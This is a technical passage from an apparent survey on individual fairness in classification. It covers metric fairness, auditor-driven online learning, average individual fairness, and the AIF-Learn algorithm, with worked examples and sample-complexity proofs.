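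For a predictor chosen from a class H, the proof uses the rules for Rademacher complexity. The differences h(x) − h(x′) have at most twice the complexity of H, by the rule for sums. Taking the absolute value and subtracting the known distance D adds little. Replacing the yes-or-no test for unfairness with a ramp of width w then multiplies the complexity by about 1/w. If H has complexity r/√n, the sampling error in the share of unfair pairs is of order r/(w√n). Allowing extra slack ε_s for the ramp and an extra share ε_q for the sampling error gives a sample size of order

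n ≈ r²·ln(1/δ) / (ε_q²·ε_s²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H that satisfies the condition on the sample with q and s also satisfies it on the population with q + ε_q and s + ε_s.

For a class of VC dimension d, r² is of order d. With r² = 21 and both tolerances at 0.05, the formula gives 3.4 million people, ignoring constants and the logarithm, compared with 8,400 for estimating ordinary error to within 0.05. The constants in the proof are also very loose. With them, the bound requires about a billion people at these tolerances and δ = 0.05, even if H has no complexity.

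Rothblum and Yona also state that learning a predictor that is both fair and nearly as accurate as the best fair predictor in H takes a sample of order r²/ε², where ε is the smallest of the tolerances. This rate does not follow from their fairness theorem, which gives 1/ε⁴ when the two fairness tolerances are equal. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, cite the result with 1/ε⁴, which is the safer reading.

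### Where does the metric come from?

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the metric. Rothblum and Yona suggest that credit scores or insurance risk scores could serve as the metric, or that a regulator could specify one. But a metric can be biased. If a credit score underrates members of some group, it places them far from equally reliable borrowers outside the group, and metric fairness permits the lender to treat them worse.

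Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, say that individual fairness has not been widely adopted because a metric is hard to obtain. They estimate one by asking experts whether person A is more like B or C, which is easier than giving a numerical distance. Their method tolerates mistaken answers but assumes that all the answers reflect a single true metric of a particular mathematical form. This assumption fails when experts disagree about what makes two people similar.

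Bechavod and colleagues use a human auditor instead of an explicit metric. People arrive in small batches, one per round. The learner announces a predictor, and the auditor reports one pair in the batch whose predictions differ too much, if there is one. She doesn't have to quantify how similar the two people are, and her standards may change from round to round. The learner converts each complaint into training data by adding several copies of the favoured person labelled "refuse" and equally many copies of the other person labelled "approve". An ordinary learning algorithm trained on the enlarged data tends to bring the two predictions closer together.

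Over T rounds, the number of rounds with a complaint grows only in proportion to √T. If the people are drawn independently from P, this bound also implies a fairness guarantee for the average of the T predictors on new people. Bechavod and colleagues prove this with a counting argument. Uniform convergence does not help, because the auditor comments only on the predictors the learner announces, and each of these depends on her earlier complaints. The average predictor can exceed the auditor's tolerance on a pair by more than j/T only if at least j of the T predictors were unfair to that pair. Each predictor is unfair to some share of all pairs, and these shares add up to order √T, so at most a share of order √T/j of the pairs can be treated unfairly by at least j predictors. Choosing j = T^(3/4) makes both the excess j/T and the share of unfair pairs of order T^(−1/4). Getting both down to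 0.05 takes on the order of 160,000 rounds, the same 1/ε⁴ scaling as with a known metric.

The 2022 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier proof. The corrected bound on complaints is weak if, in the rounds without complaints, the learner is much more accurate than any predictor that is fair in every round. The guarantee therefore depends on Bechavod and colleagues' assumption that this does not happen. They argue that the assumption is reasonable when the rounds are similar, but they do not prove that it holds.

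The guarantee also depends on whose judgement the auditor represents. In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) replace the single auditor with a panel and count a pair as unfair when a chosen fraction of the panel objects. That fraction can range from one member to the whole panel. They also account for a lender learning who repays only among the people it approves. For this harder setting, Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, allows many other ways of combining auditors' views and proves that the number of violations over T rounds grows at most like T^(5/6). The bound on violations per round therefore falls like T^(−1/6), so reducing it to 5% would take on the order of 64 million rounds. A panel makes it easier for people with different views to accept the result, but someone still has to choose its members and voting rule.

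### Average individual fairness

Kearns and colleagues consider people who face many tasks, so they need neither a metric nor an auditor. In New York, for example, students apply to many public schools through a central system, and each school can make its own admissions decisions. Internet users also see many advertisements. The platform doesn't know in advance who will advertise, but the advertisers as a whole show statistical regularities.

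Suppose four schools each assess the same four students, and each school misjudges one of them. If all four schools misjudge the same student, her error rate is 100% and everyone else's is zero. If each school misjudges a different student, all four students have an error rate of 25%. Each school's error rate is 25% in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart from the schools' error rates. The second case also shows that equal individual error rates don't require randomisation once there are several tasks.

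In the formal model, people x come from the unknown distribution P and tasks f come from a second unknown distribution Q. A task is a labelling of all individuals. For a school, f(x) could be 1 if student x meets its standard and 0 otherwise. The learner produces a mapping ψ, which takes a task f and returns a randomised classifier ψ_f for it. A fixed list of classifiers would not be enough, because the mapping also has to handle schools that were not in the training data. The individual error rate of x is

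E(x, ψ) = average over f from Q of P( h(x) ≠ f(x) ), with h drawn from ψ_f,

and the overall error err(ψ) is the average of E(x, ψ) over people drawn from P. The mapping satisfies (α, β)-average individual fairness, or (α, β)-AIF, if there is a common value γ such that, for x drawn from P,

P( |E(x, ψ) − γ| > α ) ≤ β.

If α = 0.02, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.10, at least 95% of students have error rates between 8% and 12%. The learner chooses γ along with the mapping.

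The definition equalises the risk of error, but people with the same risk can still experience different numbers of errors. If every student applies to twelve schools and each school independently misjudges her with probability 10%, about 28% of students will experience no errors and 11% will experience three or more.

It also counts all errors alike, although students care much more about being wrongly rejected than wrongly admitted. For example, one student might qualify at 90% of schools and another at 10%. If 9% of all schools wrongly reject each student and none wrongly admit either, their error rates are equal, but the first student loses a tenth of the places she deserves and the second loses nine tenths. Kearns and colleagues therefore also define versions for false positives and false negatives. The false positive rate averages only over tasks where the person's true label is negative,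 and the false negative rate only over tasks where it is positive. As with rare groups, these rates are harder to estimate because fewer observations count towards them. Only one school in ten provides information about the second student's false negative rate.

AIF treats the labels as correct. If f(x) records whom a school admitted in the past rather than who would have done well there, equal error rates only mean that the mapping reproduces the school's old decisions equally accurately for everyone. The labels therefore have to contain the judgements that metric fairness puts into the metric.

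### Coin flips and the accuracy benchmark

Deciding every case by coin toss gives everyone an error rate of one half, so it satisfies (0, 0)-AIF for every P and every Q. A constant predictor satisfies metric fairness because it treats everyone the same. Neither rule requires data, so if fairness were the only goal, no sample of people or tasks would be needed.

The sample complexity becomes interesting only when the learner must also be accurate. Kearns and colleagues measure accuracy against a benchmark called OPT, the lowest overall error of any mapping that keeps every person's error rate within α of a common value:

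OPT(α) = minimum of err(ψ) over ψ and γ, subject to |E(x, ψ) − γ| ≤ α for every x.

The question is how many people and tasks a learner needs to be approximately fair and have an error close to OPT. OPT is never above one half, because a learner can always flip a coin. Setting α = 0.5 imposes no fairness constraint, because every error rate is within 0.5 of one half. OPT is then the lowest error achievable.

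OPT can be very easy to match because it requires fairness for every person. Suppose H contains only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", and that on each task 99% of people should get one answer and the remaining 1% the other. Always following the majority gives an overall error of 1%. But the error rates of the two groups add up to 100%, so with α = 0.05 both must lie between 45% and 55%, and OPT is 45.1%. A learner that may exclude 1% of people from its guarantee can have an error of 1% and treat everyone else identically. An error close to OPT therefore doesn't prove that the predictions are good. The guarantee that Kearns and colleagues prove gives the learner this kind of leeway, because its mapping may exclude a few people and may have a wider tolerance than the benchmark.

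### Who is left out?

With β = 0.05, every member of a 2% minority, or half the members of a 10% group, may fall outside the guarantee, and the definition puts no limit on how high their error rates may be. Members of the minority are more likely than others to be excluded if the training data contain few people like them.

The method of Kearns and colleagues constrains the error rate of every person in the training data, and β enters only when they extend the result to people they have not seen. As with group guarantees, some exclusion is unavoidable, since a random sample may contain nobody from a very small group. But a sample of moderate size would include members of a 2% minority, so this doesn't justify β = 0.05 for such a group. To leave at most a tenth of that minority outside the guarantee, a learner can set β = 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The number of people in the bound of Kearns and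 colleagues grows with 1/β², so reducing β from 0.05 to 0.002 multiplies it by 625.

An audit needs less data when someone can name the group to be protected. The auditor can sample members of the minority directly, estimate their individual error rates on a set of tasks, and count how many are far from γ. AIF with a moderate β would then cover the population in general, and separate audits would cover the groups people worry about most, but small groups that nobody thinks to name would remain unprotected.

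### Equality through worse predictions

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises group fairness methods for "levelling down", or achieving equality by making predictions worse for the groups that had the best ones. This does not directly help the groups that had the worst. AIF is open to the same criticism. Suppose the most accurate mapping has an error rate of 5% for 90% of people and 35% for the other 10%, for an overall error of 8%. For α = 0.05, the gap has to shrink from 30 points to 10. One way to do this is to replace two thirds of all predictions with coin flips. The error rates then rise to 35% and 45%, which is worse for everybody.

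Minimising the overall error rules out this solution if a better one exists. For example, H may contain classifiers that reduce the minority's error rate to 15% while raising the majority's to 8%. The overall error is then 8.7%, and the fairness constraint leads the learner to a mapping that helps the minority and harms others only slightly. On data about US neighbourhoods, Kearns and colleagues found that their method did considerably better than mixing the most accurate model with coin flips.

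This reply fails if nothing in H can bring the minority's error rate below 35%. The best solution under the constraint then raises the majority's error rate to 25%, which increases the overall error to 26% and helps no one. A learner can detect this by comparing the highest individual error rates with and without the constraint. If the constraint has not lowered them, it makes sense to loosen α or collect features that predict better for the minority. Minimising the highest error rate would avoid the problem, because it gives the learner no reason to make the majority's predictions worse. But someone who thinks that people should bear a system's errors equally, even if the overall error rises, will prefer AIF.

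### People who face different tasks

The least secure assumption in AIF is that everyone's tasks come from the same distribution Q, since students choose where to apply and advertisers choose whom to target. Suppose half of all schools specialise in science and half in the arts. The mapping misjudges Ana at 20% of arts schools and no science schools, and Ben at 20% of science schools and no arts schools, so both have an error rate of 10% under Q. If both apply only to arts schools, Ana's error rate is 20% and Ben's is zero, even though the mapping satisfies AIF perfectly.

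Kearns and colleagues do little to defend using the same Q for everyone, apart from giving examples. One possible fix, adapted from their false positive version, is to average each person's errors over only the tasks that person faces. The false positive version already uses a different set of tasks for each person, namely those on which the person's true label is negative. With this fix, the guarantee would require more tasks, by a factor that depends on how small a share of the tasks each person faces.

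The repair needs a training set with the true label of every sampled person on every sampled task, but a school usually learns how well a student does only if it admits her. It also needs a record of who faces which tasks, and that pattern may change once students learn which schools tend to misjudge them. These requirements are most plausibly met when an institution assigns the tasks itself, as when a hospital runs the same diagnostic tests on every patient. If the set of tasks is also fixed and fully known, the learner can average over all of them and needs to sample only the people.

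## How fair classifiers are learned from a table of people and tasks

Kearns and colleagues propose an algorithm called AIF-Learn for average individual fairness. Its input is a table with a row for each of n sampled people and a column for each of m sampled tasks. The entry in row i and column j is f_j(x_i), the correct label of person i on task j, and no entry may be missing. The algorithm has to find a classifier for each of the m tasks so that everyone's error rate across the tasks is about the same. It also has to produce a rule for choosing classifiers on tasks outside the table, and most of its design serves this purpose.

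### The problem on the sample

For each task j, the learner chooses a randomised classifier p_j. The error rate of person i on the table is

E_i = (1/m)·Σ_j P( h(x_i) ≠ f_j(x_i) ), with h drawn from p_j.

The learner minimises the average of E_i over the n people, subject to one constraint per person:

|E_i − γ| ≤ 2α for i = 1, …, n,

where γ is a common rate that the learner also chooses. The tolerance is 2α, although the benchmark OPT uses α, because a person's error rate on m sampled tasks differs by chance from the rate over all tasks. If there are enough tasks for this difference to be at most α, the mapping that attains OPT still satisfies the constraints on the table.

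Error rates of mixtures are weighted averages, so this is a linear program, but it is far too large for the good general methods that exist for such problems. Each p_j assigns a probability to every labelling of the n people that H can produce, which can mean many millions of probabilities per task even when the VC dimension is small. A direct solution would also consist only of classifiers for the m existing tasks, with no way to produce one for task m + 1.

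### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues avoid both difficulties with a method that Agarwal and colleagues had used for group fairness. They replace the constraints with penalties. Each person has two multipliers, λ_i⁺ for an error rate too far above γ and λ_i⁻ for one too far below it. The resulting function, called the Lagrangian, is

L = (1/n)·Σ_i E_i + Σ_i [ λ_i⁺·(E_i − γ − 2α) + λ_i⁻·(γ − E_i − 2α) ].

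The learner chooses the classifiers and γ to make L small. The auditor, which is part of the program, chooses the multipliers to make L large. The multipliers can't be negative, and their sum can't exceed a bound B. If some constraints fail, the auditor does best by putting all of B on the worst violation. If none fail, it does best by setting every multiplier to zero. So when B is large enough, the learner does best by nearly satisfying all the constraints. Because L is linear in each player's choices, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone.

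The learner's side of the game turns out to be simple. Write w_i = λ_i⁺ − λ_i⁻ for the net penalty on person i's errors. For fixed multipliers, the part of L that the learner controls is

−γ·Σ_i w_i + (1/m)·Σ_j [ Σ_i (1/n + w_i)·P( h(x_i) ≠ f_j(x_i) ) ].

Each square bracket involves only one task, so the learner can solve the tasks separately. Each task is an ordinary weighted classification problem, in which the learner finds the classifier in H whose mistakes have the lowest total weight. On every task, a mistake on person i has weight 1/n for accuracy plus w_i for fairness. These n weights are the only information the tasks share. The best γ is 1 if the w_i add up to more than zero and 0 otherwise. These values are extreme, but only the average of γ over many rounds matters.

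If w_i is below −1/n, person i's weight is negative, and the learner lowers L by misclassifying them. Ordinary learning software is designed for positive weights, but Agarwal and colleagues show that flipping the person's label and using the absolute value of the weight gives an equivalent problem.

The algorithm can level down because it allows negative weights. A reviewer of the paper by Kearns and colleagues suggested replacing parity with a fixed cap on everyone's error rate. The λ_i⁻ and γ would then disappear, and no weight would fall below 1/n. But a given cap may be impossible to meet, so someone would have to search for an achievable one.

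The version of the algorithm for false positive rates changes the weights to 1/n + w_i/ρ_i for wrongly approving person i and 1/n for wrongly refusing them, where ρ_i is the share of tasks on which that person's true label is negative. The estimates of ρ_i must come from a separate batch of tasks, because the proof requires them to be independent of the labels in the table.

### How the auditor adjusts the weights

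The players reach an approximate equilibrium by playing repeatedly. In each round, the auditor sets the multipliers and the learner responds with the best classifiers for them. The auditor keeps a running score θ for each of the 2n constraints, starting at zero, and sets

λ_k = B·exp(θ_k) / ( 1 + Σ_l exp(θ_l) ),

where k and l run over the constraints. After the learner's response, the auditor adds η times the current violation to each score. For the upper constraint on person i, the violation is E_i − γ − 2α, which is negative if there is room to spare. This is the exponentiated-gradient method. Constraints that the learner keeps violating gain weight exponentially, at a speed set by the step size η.

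The algorithm divides the m tasks at random into T batches of m/T tasks, one batch per round. In each round, the auditor measures the violations using only the errors on the current batch, but the learner trains a classifier for every task. Using a fresh batch each round matters for the guarantee on new tasks, because the weights in a given round can't depend on the tasks the auditor is about to use.

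The algorithm takes α and an optimisation tolerance ν as inputs and sets

B = (1 + 2ν)/α,

T = 16·B²·(1 + 2α)²·ln(2n + 1)/ν²,

η = ν/(4·(1 + 2α)²·B).

These values come from the auditor's regret, which is how much more penalty per round the best fixed multipliers would have collected than the auditor did. The regret is at most

B·ln(2n + 1)/(ηT) + η·B·(1 + 2α)² + B·√( ln(2nT/δ)/(2m/T) ).

The values of η and T make each of the first two terms equal to ν/4. The last term comes from measuring unfairness on a batch instead of the whole table, and is at most ν/2 if the batches are large enough. Agarwal and colleagues use all the data in every round, so they don't have this term, and their bound on the number of rounds is a quarter as large.

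For α = ν = 0.05 and 1,000 people, B is 22 and T is about 28 million. Doubling the number of people adds only 9% to T, but T grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α²ν²). In practice, far fewer rounds may be enough. Kearns and colleagues report convergence after 1,000 rounds with 200 people and 50 tasks, where the formula gives 22 million for these tolerances. But 50 tasks can't fill 1,000 separate batches, so those runs must have reused tasks across rounds, which the proof does not allow.

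### What the algorithm guarantees on the table

The output for task j is the average of the T classifiers that the learner trained for it, a randomised classifier that uses each of them with probability 1/T. The common rate γ̂ is likewise the average of the γ's. The in-sample theorem requires each batch to contain on the order of log(nT/δ)/(α²ν²) tasks. Then, for any set of n people and with probability at least 1 − δ over the tasks,

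- the average error on the table is at most 2ν above that of any solution that satisfies the constraints, and
- every one of the n people has an error rate within 3α of γ̂.

The proof is short. With regret of at most ν, the average play is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ν by changing its choice. Compare the output with any solution that satisfies the constraints. That solution incurs no positive penalties, so the value of L at the output is at most the solution's error plus ν. If instead the auditor switched to putting all of B on the worst violation, it would gain at most ν, so L is at least the output's error plus B times the worst violation, minus ν. Together these give

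output error + B·(worst violation) ≤ error of the solution + 2ν.

Dropping the violation term gives the accuracy guarantee. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the worst violation is at most (1 + 2ν)/B, which equals α by the choice of B. Adding this to the permitted 2α gives 3α.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose H consists of cutoffs on a score, and Ana, Ben and Cleo have scores of 1, 2 and 3. A classifier can approve nobody, Cleo alone, both Ben and Cleo, or everyone. The table shows their correct labels on two tasks and the weights and error rates worked out below.

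| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Weight, round 1 | Weight, round 2 | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 50% |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 25% |

No cutoff gets all three people right on either task, so the average error is at least one third. Let α = 0.05 and T = 2, so each batch is a single task. The prescribed η would barely move the weights in two rounds, so take B = 2 and η = 1 instead.

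In round 1 all the scores θ are zero, so λ_i⁺ and λ_i⁻ cancel and each person has weight 1/3. On task 1, approving everyone misjudges only Ben, and approving only Cleo misjudges only Ana. On task 2, approving nobody misjudges only Ben, and approving Ben and Cleo misjudges only Cleo. Suppose the learner breaks both ties against Ben, so his error rate is 100% and the others' are zero. The w_i sum to zero, so γ = 0. The auditor then checks task 1, where the violation is 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 for Ben's upper constraint and 0 − 1 − 0.1 = −1.1 for his lower constraint. For Ana and Cleo all four values are −0.1. With η = 1, these numbers become the new scores.

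In round 2, Ben's upper multiplier is

λ⁺ = 2·e^0.9 / ( 1 + e^0.9 + e^−1.1 + 4·e^−0.1 ) ≈ 0.66,

and his lower one is 0.09. His weight is therefore 0.33 + 0.66 − 0.09, or 0.91 before rounding. The multipliers for Ana and Cleo still cancel. Misjudging Ben now costs more than misjudging both of the others, so the learner approves only Cleo on task 1, which is wrong for Ana, and approves Ben and Cleo on task 2, which is wrong for Cleo. The w_i have a positive sum, so γ = 1.

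Averaging the two rounds gives Ben an error rate of 50% and Ana and Cleo 25% each. The largest gap between two people has fallen from 100 points to 25, and the average error is still one third. Using the round 2 classifiers two thirds of the time would give all three people the same error rate, but two rounds are too few to find this mixture.

The example also shows what goes wrong when batches are small. In round 2 the auditor checks only task 2, where the learner judged Ana correctly, so it misses her error on task 1. Her error rate then looks far too low compared with γ = 1. In a third round her weight would be −0.23, so the learner would gain by misjudging her. If the batch had contained both tasks, Ana and Cleo would each have had a weight of 0.06.

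### Extending the rule to a new task

AIF-Learn keeps the weight vectors from all T rounds. To find a classifier for a new task f, it solves T weighted classification problems on the n training people. Problem t uses the labels f(x_i) and the weights 1/n + w_i from round t. The randomised classifier for f is the average of the T resulting classifiers. For a task in the table, this procedure reproduces the classifier the algorithm had already learned.

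Suppose a third task arrives on which the correct labels for Ana, Ben and Cleo are 1, 1 and 0. With either round's weights, the best cutoff approves all three and misjudges only Cleo, so the rule approves all three. The rule can handle the new task without solving the old ones again. Roth's slides on the work of Kearns and colleagues present this ability as a requirement for making decisions as tasks arrive.

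Classifying a new person requires no labels, because the classifiers apply to anyone whose features are known. On task 1, for example, the mixture gives a newcomer with a score of 1.5 a 50% chance of approval. But a new task needs a correct label for every one of the n training people. A school that joins an admissions system with 10,000 training students would have to determine which of them meet its standard, including those who never applied, before it could get a classifier for anyone else. It can't label a different group of students, because each weight belongs to a particular training student. With an ordinary learner, the school could label whichever students were easiest to sample, and only as many as its own task required.

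The same reviewer of the Kearns and colleagues paper called this dependence on the original people a definite limitation that the paper did not communicate properly. The criticism is fair, since "generalises to new tasks" could suggest that a description of the task is enough. Labelling the original people for a new task is easy in the paper's own experiment, where the "people" are US neighbourhoods and each task is a column of census data, so a new column already has a value for every neighbourhood. It might also be manageable for a hospital that stores samples from a fixed panel of patients and can run each new test on all of them. It is likely to be impractical if each label requires an interview or a loan.

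The algorithm also requires a lot of computation and storage. With 1,000 people and 28 million rounds, it would store 28 billion weights and train 28 million classifiers for each new task. Someone with only a few decisions to make can draw a round at random for each decision and train only that round's classifier, which gives the same probabilities. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, notes that exponentiated-gradient methods have to store every intermediate model to make predictions, which is less feasible for very large models, and that practitioners with such models prefer to try a grid of fixed penalties and keep the best single classifier. A grid isn't feasible here because average individual fairness would need about one dimension per person, and Agarwal and colleagues already found that grids of three to six dimensions took too much computation.

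### The oracle behind the algorithm

The theorem assumes an oracle, a subroutine that always finds the best classifier in H for any weighted problem. No known efficient method can do this for every data set, and the same is true of the search for the worst-treated group in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Implementations instead use a heuristic, such as logistic regression or boosting, and Kearns and colleagues used a heuristic for linear thresholds. The approach is still in use, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method of Agarwal and colleagues to more than two classes.

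An imperfect heuristic weakens the accuracy guarantee more than the fairness guarantee. Suppose the learner's choice in each round gives a value of L up to κ above the lowest possible. The proof above then gives an error within 2ν + 2κ of the best solution, while the bound on the worst violation rises by only 2κ/B. But κ can be large, because the absolute values of the weights in a round can add up to as much as 1 + B. With B = 22, a heuristic whose choice is worse than the best classifier by 1% of this total has κ = 0.23. This adds only 0.02 to the fairness bound, but it adds 0.46 to the error bound, which makes the error bound nearly useless.

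In slides on the work of Kearns and colleagues, Roth says that such algorithms need experimental checks, since a proof can assume that the oracle solves problems no real heuristic could. Once training ends, anyone can easily check fairness on the table by computing the n individual error rates and seeing whether they lie within 3α of γ̂, however well the heuristic worked. Accuracy is harder to check because the error of the best fair solution is unknown. A high error may mean either that fairness requires it on these tasks or that the heuristic missed a better classifier.

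## The number of people

AIF-Learn can keep every error rate in its table within 3α of the common rate γ̂, but its users care mostly about people who are not in the table. If the m tasks are fixed, as in a hospital that runs the same diagnostic tests on every patient, only the people are a random sample. That sample must be large enough that equal error rates in the table imply nearly equal error rates for new people drawn from P.

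Kearns and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

n ≥ Õ( (m·d + log(1/(ν²δ))) / (α²β²) ).

With probability at least 1 − 5δ, the mapping then satisfies (5α, β)-AIF on the m tasks, and its overall error is at most OPT + O(ν) + O(αβ). Here O(·) leaves out constant factors, and OPT is the benchmark for the same m tasks.

The guarantee is weaker for new people than for the people in the table. With α = β = 0.05, everyone in the table has an error rate within 15 percentage points of γ̂, while 95% of new people have an error rate within 25 points of it. Reducing the 25 points to 5 requires α = 0.01, which multiplies the bound on n by 25.

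The factor m is surprising because each additional task gives the learner one more classifier to choose but also n new labels, one for each person, so the amount of data per classifier stays the same. The factor is also large, because AIF-Learn needs a separate batch of tasks for each round. The earlier example with α = ν = 0.05 and 1,000 people took 28 million rounds, so m has to be at least 28 million there.

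### Why mixtures need their own proof

For ordinary error rates, uniform convergence for the classifiers in H extends to all mixtures of them. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), which aims for the lowest possible error in the worst-off group, relies on this. It bounds the gap between sample error and true error in group i by a term of order √((d·log n_i + log(1/δ))/n_i), where n_i is the number of group members in the sample. The same bound holds for randomised classifiers. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) uses the same argument for its own group error rates.

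Average individual fairness counts the people who are too far from γ, and the extension fails for such counts. As an extreme example, let H contain "approve everyone", "approve nobody" and, for each possible person a, "approve only a". This class shatters some pairs of people but no three, since it cannot approve exactly two of them, so d = 2. Suppose there is one task, and the correct decision is to refuse everyone. Suppose also that there are so many possible people that a new person is almost never in the sample. Now take a sample of 1,000 people and a mixture that picks one of them at random and approves only that person. Everyone in the sample has an error rate of 0.1%, and everyone else has an error rate of zero.

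Let the tolerance be α = 0.05 and let γ = 0.0505. The people in the sample are 0.0495 away from γ, which is within the tolerance, but everyone else is 0.0505 away. The share of people outside the tolerance is therefore 0% in the sample and 100% in the population. A larger sample does not help, because the same construction works for a million people with a γ closer to 0.05. The unmixed classifiers in H do not have this problem, because their class of error patterns has a small VC dimension, so the standard theorem applies.

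The harm to new people in this example is tiny, because their error rates differ from those in the sample by only a tenth of a percentage point. A slightly wider tolerance for new people would include them all. Any proof that covers every mixture must widen the tolerance somewhat, and the theorem widens it from 3α to 5α.

### Replacing each mixture by a short list

Kearns and colleagues deal with mixtures by approximating them. For each task j, imagine drawing r classifiers independently from the learned mixture p̂_j and replacing the mixture by an equal-weight average of those r. They call the result an r-sparse classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, a person's error rate under the short lists is probably close to the error rate under the original mixtures. They choose

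r = ln(12nm/δ) / (2α²),

which makes the error rates of all n people accurate to within α, with probability at least 1 − δ/6. The lists exist only in the proof, and AIF-Learn never has to draw them.

The proof then moves between the mixtures and the lists as follows.

1. Under the mixtures, every sampled person is within 3α of γ̂.
2. Under the short lists, every sampled person is therefore within 4α.
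3. If n is large enough, at most a share β/2 of the population is further than 4α from γ̂ under the short lists.
4. For all but another β/2 of the population, the short lists are accurate to within α, so at most a share β is further than 5α from γ̂ under the mixtures.

The fourth step needs a separate argument because the lists must be accurate for people outside the sample. Kearns and colleagues imagine a fresh sample of n people. The lists are probably accurate for all of them, which would be very unlikely if the lists were inaccurate for more than β/2 of the population.

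*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) uses short lists for a similar reason. It measures unfairness as an average over pairs of people, so ordinary uniform convergence for single classifiers does not cover it either. The proof also approximates every mixture by a sparse one and then counts the sparse mixtures.

### Counting the lists

The third step needs uniform convergence over all possible short lists, since the learner's choice depends on the sample. The proof uses the two-sample argument from the standard theorem. For a fixed set of lists and a fixed γ, the share of people outside the tolerance differs between the two samples by more than β/2 with probability at most 4·exp(−nβ²/8).

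By Sauer's lemma, H can label the 2n people in about (2n)^d ways. A set of short lists contains r classifiers for each of m tasks, so there are about (2n)^(d·r·m) combinations. The common rate γ̂ is an average of T values that are each 0 or 1, which gives it T + 1 possible values. The union bound then limits the probability of failure to roughly

(2n)^(d·r·m) · (T + 1) · 4·exp(−nβ²/8),

and setting this equal to δ/2 gives

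n ≈ (8/β²)·( d·r·m·ln(2n) + ln(8(T + 1)/δ) ).

Each factor in the theorem comes from one of these steps. The dimension d comes from counting labellings, and 1/β² comes from estimating a share of people to within about β. The factor 1/α² is the length of the lists. The term log(1/(ν²δ)) covers the failure probability and the possible values of γ̂, whose number grows with 1/ν². The theorem also divides this last term by α², although the count does not require it.

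### Where the factor m comes from

Kearns and colleagues explain the factor m by saying that "there are m hypotheses to be learned". This is true, but it doesn't show that the factor is necessary, because the fairness condition depends only on each person's average over the m tasks.

In the proof, r is large enough to make the short lists accurate for every person on every task separately. With 1,000 people, 50 tasks and α = δ = 0.05, r is about 3,260, so the proof uses about 163,000 classifiers. But fairness requires only the average over tasks to be accurate, and independent errors on different tasks partly cancel in that average.

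A small change to the proof exploits this. Instead of r classifiers for every task, draw s pairs in total, each consisting of a task chosen at random from the m and a classifier drawn from that task's mixture. For any person, the share of pairs in which the classifier misjudges that person on the chosen task is an average of s independent draws, whose expected value is the person's error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality,

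s = ln(12n/δ) / (2α²)

pairs are enough for all n people at once. In the example this is about 2,480 pairs, and the number does not grow with m.

There are m ways to choose the task in a pair and about (2n)^d ways for the classifier to label the people, so the number of combinations is about (m·(2n)^d)^s. Its logarithm is s·(d·ln(2n) + ln m). The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives, apart from logarithms of n and 1/δ, a sample of order

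n ≈ (d + log m) / (α²β²).

The factor m has turned into an added log m. The original proof therefore has the factor because it approximates each task's mixture separately.

### Removing m with a ramp

A different argument removes even the log m. It seems to be unpublished for average individual fairness, but it uses only standard lemmas. Rothblum and Yona used the same kind of ramp for metric fairness on a single task.

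Fix the m tasks. Let E(x) be person x's error rate across them under some choice of m mixtures, and let u(x) = |E(x) − γ|. Replace the yes-or-no test "is u(x) greater than 5α?" with a ramp:

- ramp(u) = 0 if u ≤ 3α
- ramp(u) = (u − 3α)/(2α) if 3α < u < 5α
- ramp(u) = 1 if u ≥ 5α

Anyone further than 5α from γ has a ramp value of 1, so the share of such people in the population is at most the population average of the ramp. In the sample, AIF-Learn keeps everyone within 3α of γ̂, so the sample average of the ramp is zero. The remaining step is to bound the difference between the two averages for all mixtures and all values of γ simultaneously.

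For functions with values between 0 and 1, the standard Rademacher bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

population average ≤ sample average + 2·R(ramps) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

(The earlier bound for classifiers had R(H) without the 2 because it wrote their outputs as ±1, which doubles their complexity.)

The ramp climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 2α, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1/(2α), and taking the distance from γ does not increase this constant. By the Lipschitz rule and the rule for sums,

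R(ramps) ≤ (1/(2α)) · ( R(E) + R(γ) ),

where R(E) is the complexity of all possible error-rate functions and R(γ) accounts for the free choice of γ. The second is small. The best γ between 0 and 1 can match the random signs only through their average, and this gives at most 1/(2√n).

The number of tasks could enter only through R(E). The function E is an average of m functions, one for each task, so by the rule for sums its complexity is at most the average of theirs:

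R(E) ≤ (1/m)·( R(E₁) + … + R(E_m) ).

For a single classifier h on task j, the error on person i is h(x_i) if the correct label is 0 and 1 − h(x_i) if it is 1. A correct label of 1 therefore only reverses that person's random sign, which is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Bartlett and Mendelson proved that mixtures do not add to the complexity. So every R(E_j) equals R(H), and so does the average of all m of them.

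Putting the pieces together, with probability at least 1 − δ over the people,

share of people further than 5α from γ̂ ≤ ( R(H) + 1/(2√n) )/α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Since R(H) is at most c·√(d/n) for some constant c, the first term is at most β/2 once n ≥ 4·(c√d + 1/2)²/(α²β²). The second is at most β/2 once n ≥ 2·ln(1/δ)/β². A sample of order

n ≈ d/(α²β²) + log(1/δ)/β²

is therefore enough for fairness to new people, however many tasks there are. The guarantee on the table can itself fail with probability δ over the tasks, so the total failure probability is at most 2δ.

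The number of people needed does not depend on the number of tasks, because additional tasks give the learner more choices but make each choice matter less. With 100 tasks, the learner picks 100 classifiers, but each affects only a hundredth of a person's error rate. If the learner tries to make the error rates follow random noise, each task can reach a correlation of order √(d/n) with the noise, and the average over 100 tasks is still of that order.

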